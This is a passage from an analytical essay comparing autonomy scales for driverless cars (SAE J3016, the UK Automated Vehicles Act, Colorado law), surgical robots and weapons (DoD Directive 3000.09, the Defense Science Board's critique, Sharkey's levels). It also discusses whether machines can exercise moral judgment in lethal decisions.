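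One reply is that the comparison with a sociopath depends on facts about people. A sociopath is alarming partly because he might break the rules when nobody is watching. If the machine is certain to behave well, as the argument assumes, that worry disappears and the remaining unease may be only a habit. Another reply treats the weapon as an instrument. Nobody objects that a bullet lacks good intentions, because the reasons that matter belong to the person who fired it. This works well for a missile that a soldier has locked onto a tank, but less well for a weapon that selects its own targets, because the commander had reasons for attacking that kind of target but none for attacking the particular one selected.

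Purves and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their argument. A landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, so their objection would apply to it but not to an ordinary landmine. They add that sparing civilians would count heavily in favour of the selective landmine. They do not propose an absolute ban on autonomous weapons, and they allow that significantly better moral performance could outweigh their objection. This makes their position easier to defend but limits its practical effect, because a government that believed a weapon would save many civilians could accept the argument and still buy the weapon.

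The argument may cover too much, since a driverless car may also have to choose between lives. Purves and colleagues hope that their objections do not condemn such cars but admit that this conclusion may be unavoidable. In their view, the cars' advantage is that they make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than human drivers. According to reports they cite, Google's cars had driven more than 700,000 miles by 2014 without being involved in an accident, while a human driver would have had about 2.5 accidents over that distance. They also argue that passengers give up little autonomy, since passengers choose the destination and could retake control of Google's car. Passengers in today's driverless taxis cannot retake control.

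When a car faces a choice between lives, Purves and colleagues suggest that it may be clearer to ask what its programmers should have designed it to do. That leaves the moral judgment to people who have time to think, as J3016 also does. Cars and weapons then differ mainly in purpose. A car would face such a choice rarely and by accident, whereas an army would deploy an autonomous weapon to decide what to attack. The objection therefore applies to both, but for cars, fewer road deaths could outweigh it more easily.

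### The argument that good behaviour is enough

Arkin (2009), a roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not fire first to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. It does not get tired, frightened or angry, and it can combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. Arkin compared such robots with actual soldiers. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating them.

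His design includes an "ethical governor", a program between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. The governor checks the proposal against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it breaks any of them. Otherwise, the governor compares the expected damage to civilians and their property with the military importance of the target, and looks for a weapon and firing position that keep the damage acceptable. In one simulated test, based on a real event in 2006, the governor withheld fire from Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery.

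The governor may count as an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scheme, because it represents prohibitions and uses them to decide. But someone must first specify, or train it to recognise, which figures are fighters and where the cemetery ends. People must also decide in advance how much damage a target of each kind justifies, which requires much of the moral judgment. The simulation shows that a machine can apply such decisions once it has the facts, but doesn't show whether it can find those facts in a street full of rubble and frightened people. Arkin's comparison with soldiers counts the times they fall below the law but leaves out the times they show more restraint than the law requires, as Scharre's team did. A governor could include a rule against shooting children, but its designers would have to foresee every case of that sort.

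Other defenders of machines go further and judge moral competence by performance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes consequentialism as the view that the value of an action's consequences fully explains why it is right or wrong. On that view, a weapon that reliably produces the best available outcome needs nothing more for its actions to be right. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes a similarly practical approach to blame. Because military robots will sometimes err, it recommends building them to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. Blame could then help correct a robot even if it feels no guilt, although critics would say that correcting a machine is not the same as holding it responsible.

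Allen and two colleagues had earlier proposed a test of moral performance modelled on Turing's test of intelligence. In one version, a machine passes if judges rate its moral answers at least as highly as a human's. Aharoni and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showing 299 US adults moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4 without identifying the source. The participants rated the model's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. When asked to guess the source, they did better than chance, so the model did not pass as human.

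This result weakens the claim that software cannot produce anything resembling moral reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about software's ability to make moral decisions, because good prose may have raised the ratings, and explaining why a theft is wrong takes different skills from deciding whether to fire. It also doesn't rebut the argument about right reasons, which applies even to a machine that gives the right answers.

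The reasons behind behaviour can matter even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose a weapon passes every test by treating camouflage clothing as the sign of a soldier. In a forest during hunting season, it will attack hunters. A soldier who spares civilians because their lives matter will probably look for other signs when clothing stops being reliable. A developer therefore has a practical reason to find out what a machine's good behaviour depends on, whether or not the machine has reasons in the philosophical sense.

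International debate mixes claims about present technology with claims about machines in general. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that international law requires. Better technology could resolve that concern. The *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of what technology cannot yet do, and pointed to cars that learn to avoid pedestrians. It recommended focusing on people's role in decisions to kill. The argument from right reasons does not depend on the state of technology. Governments have not adopted either position in a binding rule, and in November 2026 they extended the Geneva talks for two more years.

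### A missing level or a separate axis

Moral judgment would not fit as a new top level on any of these scales, because the existing levels rank autonomy, and a machine can have autonomy without ethical sensitivity or the reverse. MedEthEx weighs ethical duties but does not control anything, and a loitering munition can attack without weighing any duties. If SAE added a Level 6 for cars that choose well between harms, the scale would not recognize that ability in a Level 3 car with the same software. The new level would also suggest that moral safeguards can wait until a machine is fully independent, although people need them much earlier.

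A separate axis is the better choice, as Wallach and Allen proposed, provided that it records testable behaviour. A supplier might show that a munition breaks off its attack in 98 of 100 trials when an ambulance appears beside the target. That would be useful evidence that the munition responds to ambulances under those conditions, but not that it could judge how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. A single score for "ethics" would therefore mislead buyers as badly as a single score for autonomy.

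A machine's place on the ethical sensitivity axis does not show whether it is exercising moral judgment or imitating it. Purves and colleagues' second argument would apply even to a machine at the very top of the axis, while a consequentialist would say that such a machine lacks nothing. No behavioural test can settle this disagreement, because it is about what the same behaviour amounts to. For present machines, the cautious position is to treat ethical sensitivity as a property they can have to some degree and moral judgment as something people must supply. A supplier who advertises an "ethical" weapon has at most described its ethical sensitivity, and Directive 3000.09 still requires that commanders and operators be as able to exercise judgment with it as with any other weapon.

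## Why the scales diverge

A J3016 level can't be converted into a weapon category because the two schemes classify different things. Four factors could explain why the scales differ: their purpose, the structure of the task, the law on responsibility for harm, and copying from earlier scales. Purpose has the most evidence. The structure of the task explains many of the criteria, and copying explains why the medical levels closely resemble the driving levels. The law on responsibility for harm influenced the driving levels but explains little about the medical or weapons scales.

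### Purpose

The effect of a scale's purpose is easiest to test where people have classified similar machines for different reasons, as the US military has done with its uncrewed vehicles. NIST's working group wanted to measure the vehicles' autonomy, so it scored them on three axes. The Defense Science Board wanted to help people design and buy them, and in 2012 it proposed a framework that produces no score. Directive 3000.09 uses categories to determine which weapons need senior review.

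Classifications of automated driving also differ with their purpose. SAE wrote six levels to give engineers a shared vocabulary. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 governs which vehicles may drive themselves on public roads, and Parliament left the SAE levels out of it, using a pass-or-fail self-driving test instead.

| Field | Scheme | What its authors wanted it for | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
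| Military | NIST's framework | Measuring uncrewed systems | Scores on three axes |
| Military | Defense Science Board's framework | Designing and buying them | Three views of a design, with no score |
| Military | Directive 3000.09 | Deciding which weapons need senior review | Named categories |
| Driving | J3016 | A shared engineering vocabulary | Six levels |
| Driving | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorising vehicles | A test that a vehicle passes or fails |
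| Medicine | LASR | Comparing surgical robots | Six levels |
| Medicine | Billing categories | Paying for the doctor's remaining work | Three categories, one with three levels |

A scheme that officials use to make a decision tends to have few classes and one important boundary. A weapon either goes to the senior reviewers or it does not, so distinguishing a fifth level from a sixth would not help them decide anything. According to *A human touch* (2016), a book chapter on the directive, the drafters defined autonomous weapons by the selection and engagement of targets because they wanted to concentrate on lethality, where human judgment and the law of armed conflict apply.

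A scale's purpose doesn't fully explain its design. Yang and colleagues hoped to help regulators, but they chose six levels mainly because the driving scale had six. The FDA already sorted devices by risk and had no obvious use for six levels of autonomy.

### The shape of the task

The structure of each task largely explains the criteria its scale uses. Driving requires continuous steering and watching the road, so J3016 can divide these duties between driver and system, and it needs a rule for what happens when the system stops performing them. Surgery has stages, and LASR records who plans, who chooses and who cuts. In an attack, one decision matters most, and the directive's categories depend on who makes it.

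The stages of a task are a poor guide to the form of its autonomy scale. Surgery has the same stages whether the classifier uses LASR's six levels or the IEC's separate assessment of four functions. The Defense Science Board divided a drone's mission into a beginning, a main part and an end, with different work for the computer in each, but planning, take-off and landing do not affect the drone's category under the directive.

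Choosing a target can also happen in stages. *A human touch* gives the example of a US long-range anti-ship missile that can fly hundreds of miles after an aircraft releases it, then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. The United States calls it semi-autonomous. If the crew chooses a particular ship, the missile must still recognise that ship among others long after launch, so the crew makes part of the choice and the software completes it. *A human touch* argues that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is becoming hard to see. The drafters could have split target selection into stages, as LASR splits planning from choosing, but they treated it as one decision because they needed a point at which to require approval.

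### What the law attaches to a classification

Law helped shape the driving levels before SAE published them. In 2012 a working group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) sorted driving automation into five degrees and examined the legal consequences of each in Germany. It concluded that the degrees that let drivers stop watching the road conflicted with drivers' legal duties at the time. SAE's J3016 has the same boundary, between Levels 2 and 3.

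Legislators have since taken different views of whether a statute needs the levels. Suppose a car breaks the speed limit while the person in the driver's seat reads a book. Under the British Act, who has committed an offence depends on whether the government has authorised the feature as self-driving. If it has, the person is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. The company responsible for the feature answers to the regulator instead. The person loses this protection if the car asks them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. If the feature only assists the driver, the person is still driving and can be prosecuted.

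A vehicle passes the Act's test only if its maker intends one of its features to drive without a person controlling the vehicle or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The vehicle must also be able to do this safely and legally. J3016 relies on design intent, so a maker could correctly describe a dangerous prototype as Level 4 even though it would fail the British test.

The Act also groups vehicles differently from J3016. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 motorway feature could both have a user-in-charge with the same legal protection. A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator takes on duties for the journey. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

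Colorado's 2017 law instead defined an automated driving system by reference to Levels 4 and 5 of J3016 as the standard stood in September 2016. A Level 3 feature falls outside that definition. The reference meant lawmakers did not have to write their own description of the technology. SAE has since revised J3016, but new editions do not change the statute, so anyone applying the law has to consult the 2016 version.

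The Colorado law permits a system that can comply with the traffic laws that apply to it, and leaves liability for a crash to existing law. Although it uses SAE's levels, it does less to settle who is responsible for harm than the statute that avoids them. Colorado also needed only one boundary from the six levels, between 3 and 4. That fits the pattern in the table, since lawmakers making a decision may use even a finely graded scale as a test with two outcomes.

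Responsibility for harm does little to explain the weapons categories. A weapon's category under the directive determines whether it needs senior review, but people remain responsible for using it whatever the category. A War on the Rocks article on myths about these weapons stresses that the humans who authorise force before a weapon is deployed are accountable. If the drafters had designed the categories to assign blame, the directive would probably transfer responsibility to someone else when a weapon became autonomous, and it contains no such rule.

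In medicine, LASR is a proposal in a journal, so moving a robot from Level 2 to Level 3 does not by itself change anyone's legal duties. A court would look at what the surgeon, hospital and manufacturer did, and the level might help describe their roles but would not decide the case.

### Who copied whom

SAE's committee built on the German work. Levels 0 to 4 in the first edition of J3016 closely matched BASt's five degrees, and SAE added Level 5 for a system that could drive everywhere. SAE also used the names differently. "High automation" in a German report from 2012 corresponds to SAE's Level 3, which SAE called "conditional", and BASt's "full automation" corresponds to Level 4, which SAE called "high".

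Medicine openly copied its levels from driving, as their names show. Copying best explains features that suit neither the purpose nor the task, such as a surgical Level 4 that shares its name with the driving level but still needs a doctor's supervision. The IEC published an alternative based on four functions in 2017, the same year as Yang and colleagues' editorial. LASR later combined the two approaches by sorting the stages of an operation into the borrowed levels.

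The history of the weapons categories is less clear. The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy, and about four months later the first directive appeared without any. The timing alone doesn't show that the advice influenced the directive, so both the advice and the evidence of its influence need examining.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

The Pentagon's acquisition office requested the study in March 2010 to find new opportunities to use autonomy and the obstacles to using it. The task force found that the armed services, and even groups within a single service, were spending time and money on rival definitions. In *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, a briefing on the results, co-chairs Murphy and Shields (2012) gave this recommendation: "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

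The board's main complaint was that planners had misused Sheridan's work. His levels described how a person and a computer were sharing a job at a given moment. Planners had turned them into roadmaps, as if engineers should finish one level and then start building the next. According to the Defense Science Board, this had several bad effects:

- Designers concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected the displays and controls that operators need to check its work.
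- Programmes produced brittle machines, which performed well in expected conditions and needed extra staff when something changed.
- Planners assumed that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission, although the division of work changes from one phase to the next.
- Commanders came to picture autonomy as a machine acting without limits, and trusted it less.

The board drew on Pentagon studies, briefings and its members' experience. It gives good reasons to distrust the roadmaps, but it does not show how much of the brittleness the roadmaps caused, because it did not compare projects that used levels with similar projects that did not. Rushed wartime deployment, which the board also criticised, could have caused some of the same problems.

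Its replacement looks at a design in three ways. One view covers the people who use the system, from the drone's pilot to the team leader and the mission commander, and shows which of their mental tasks the computer could take over. Another follows the mission over time. The last sets out five trade-offs:

| Trade-off | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Best performance in expected conditions, or resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes brittle |
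| Efficiency, or thoroughness in checking a plan | The system keeps following a plan that no longer fits |
| Central control, or control spread across several units | Coordination becomes expensive |
| A close view of one place, or a view of the whole area | People receive more data than they can use |
| Short-term goals, or long-term ones | Cooperation breaks down |

The Predator drone shows why the board wanted designers to discuss these trade-offs openly. The additional data it collected required 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. A higher autonomy level would reflect the improvement in the aircraft but not the extra work for its analysts.

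The framework would be useful in a design meeting, but it could not have replaced the directive. Two engineers could agree on every entry in all three views of a drone and still not know whether it needed senior review. Someone would have to add a rule about which entry mattered, and that rule would again divide systems into categories.

### Did the study influence the directive?

There is no direct evidence that the study led to the directive. The Pentagon's acquisition office sponsored the study, while its policy office issued the directive. Scharre (2023) writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that he led the working group that drafted the directive, and the board does not list him among the task force's members. An early note from the Federation of American Scientists mentions both documents without suggesting that one led to the other. The study is not among the six other Pentagon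 directives and instructions that open the reference list in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), but such lists mostly cite binding policy, so its absence there means little.

The original directive partly matches the board's recommendations. It covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions", according to the Department of Defense, and this attention to functions is close to what the board recommended. But the board also objected to treating autonomy as a property of a vehicle, and the directive's central definition makes it a property of a weapon. The board also wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy, while the directive's guidelines were meant to reduce failures that could lead to attacks on unintended targets.

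The drafters may well have read the study, since it circulated in the same department. But their reported wish to focus on lethality is enough to explain the directive's form, even if the study had no influence.

The study's influence on research planning is easier to document. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing on the Pentagon's autonomy research, which had a budget of $149 million in fiscal year 2015, opened with the board's three-part framework. The briefing still called for systems that allow "different levels of authority, control, and collaboration", but those levels were to change during a mission.

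In 2012 the Defense Science Board counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) excluded systems that follow prescriptive rules without deviation, and required an autonomous system to compose and choose among courses of action. A warship's gun that fires according to fixed rules might fail that test but would still be autonomous under the directive. The new definition let research planners separate old technology from new, but it would have been a poor trigger for senior review, because a weapon with simple rules can also choose the wrong target.

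### The general case against levels

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) extended the board's criticism to levels of any kind. Bradshaw and his colleagues named the study as the immediate reason for their article, and one of them, David Woods, had served on the task force. The article therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the board's case.

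Autonomy can mean self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious that a large team of engineers directed them closely. A machine with more freedom than ability is more dangerous, since it is free to act in situations it cannot handle. A single autonomy level can't distinguish a capable machine under close control from an incapable one that nobody is controlling.

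Bradshaw and colleagues add several objections to levels in particular. It is not always clear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale. Levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and physical action, as equivalent. They also imply that people and machines take turns, when they often work at the same time, and leave out the help that each gives the other. Finally, levels do not account for context. A household thermostat works well alone indoors but would be useless outdoors in an Antarctic winter.

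These objections are strongest against a general scale such as Sheridan and Verplank's. J3016 avoids some of them because it covers one task and classifies one feature at a time. Its levels also depend heavily on what the driver must do, so the objection that levels leave out people is only partly fair. The objection about context still applies, because the number shows only whether a feature's operating conditions are limited. Removing the numbers would not answer every objection. The directive has no levels, but the term "semi-autonomous" does not indicate whether a missile can reliably find the ship its crew chose.

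The best defence of levels is that people need a common language before they can compare what they have learned. Eley and colleagues call J3016 a "learning device" for this reason. On this view, even an imperfect level is useful because it lets people in different companies discover that they disagree about the same thing. SAE published their report and is not a neutral judge of its own standard. Eley and colleagues also acknowledge that the field has struggled to accommodate hybrid visions of automation.

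The critics accept part of this defence. The Defense Science Board recognised that Sheridan had meant to provide a vocabulary, and aimed its harshest criticism at people who used it as a plan. Engineers can use J3016's levels to describe a feature as Level 2, for example, but the standard gives no basis for treating the levels as steps in development, as a company does when it plans to finish Level 3 before starting Level 4.

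### Proposals for new levels, or for none

Some proposals would bring levels to weapons. In 2014 Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and opponent of autonomous weapons, suggested five levels of human control, which resemble Sheridan and Verplank's more than SAE's:

1. A person considers and selects the target before starting an attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses from it.
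3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey's scale separates cases that the directive can group together. If approval counts as selecting the target, weapons at his first three levels are all semi-autonomous under the directive. Sharkey thought the differences mattered because people tend to accept a single suggestion from a computer without looking for reasons to reject it. An official checking whether operators have enough time and information would learn more from his levels than from the directive's category.

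A level number would not show what a weapon attacks or where. A gun that gives a sailor two seconds to veto a shot at an incoming missile and a drone that gives its operator two seconds to veto an attack in a crowded street would both be at level 4. The United States has opposed defining autonomous weapons by levels. An SAE-style scale would also need a safe fallback, which some weapons don't have.

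Other proposals would keep the directive's categories but change what they cover. Just Security argues for updating the definitions, and CSIS would extend them to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Both changes would fit more easily into the existing review than a new scale would, because officials would still apply one boundary.

In driving, by contrast, the pressure is towards more automation. An essay in Technology and Society argues that the SAE levels make a poor roadmap because they point in one direction and leave out "the desirability of the destination". A town might get more from a slow shuttle on one route than from years of work towards a car that can go anywhere. SAE can fairly reply that J3016 doesn't rank features by merit, but that won't help much if investors and governments treat Level 5 as the goal.

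In 2023 Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, proposed describing consumer cars in plainer terms: whether the driver's eyes must stay on the road, whether the hands may leave the wheel, and whether the car needs a driver at all. Drivers would find "eyes on" easier to follow than "Level 2". But "eyes off" can cover both Level 3 and Level 4, which give the user different duties. A carmaker could print both the plain term and the level in the manual. Dropping the levels would be harder, because laws such as Colorado's would then refer to a scale that engineers no longer used.
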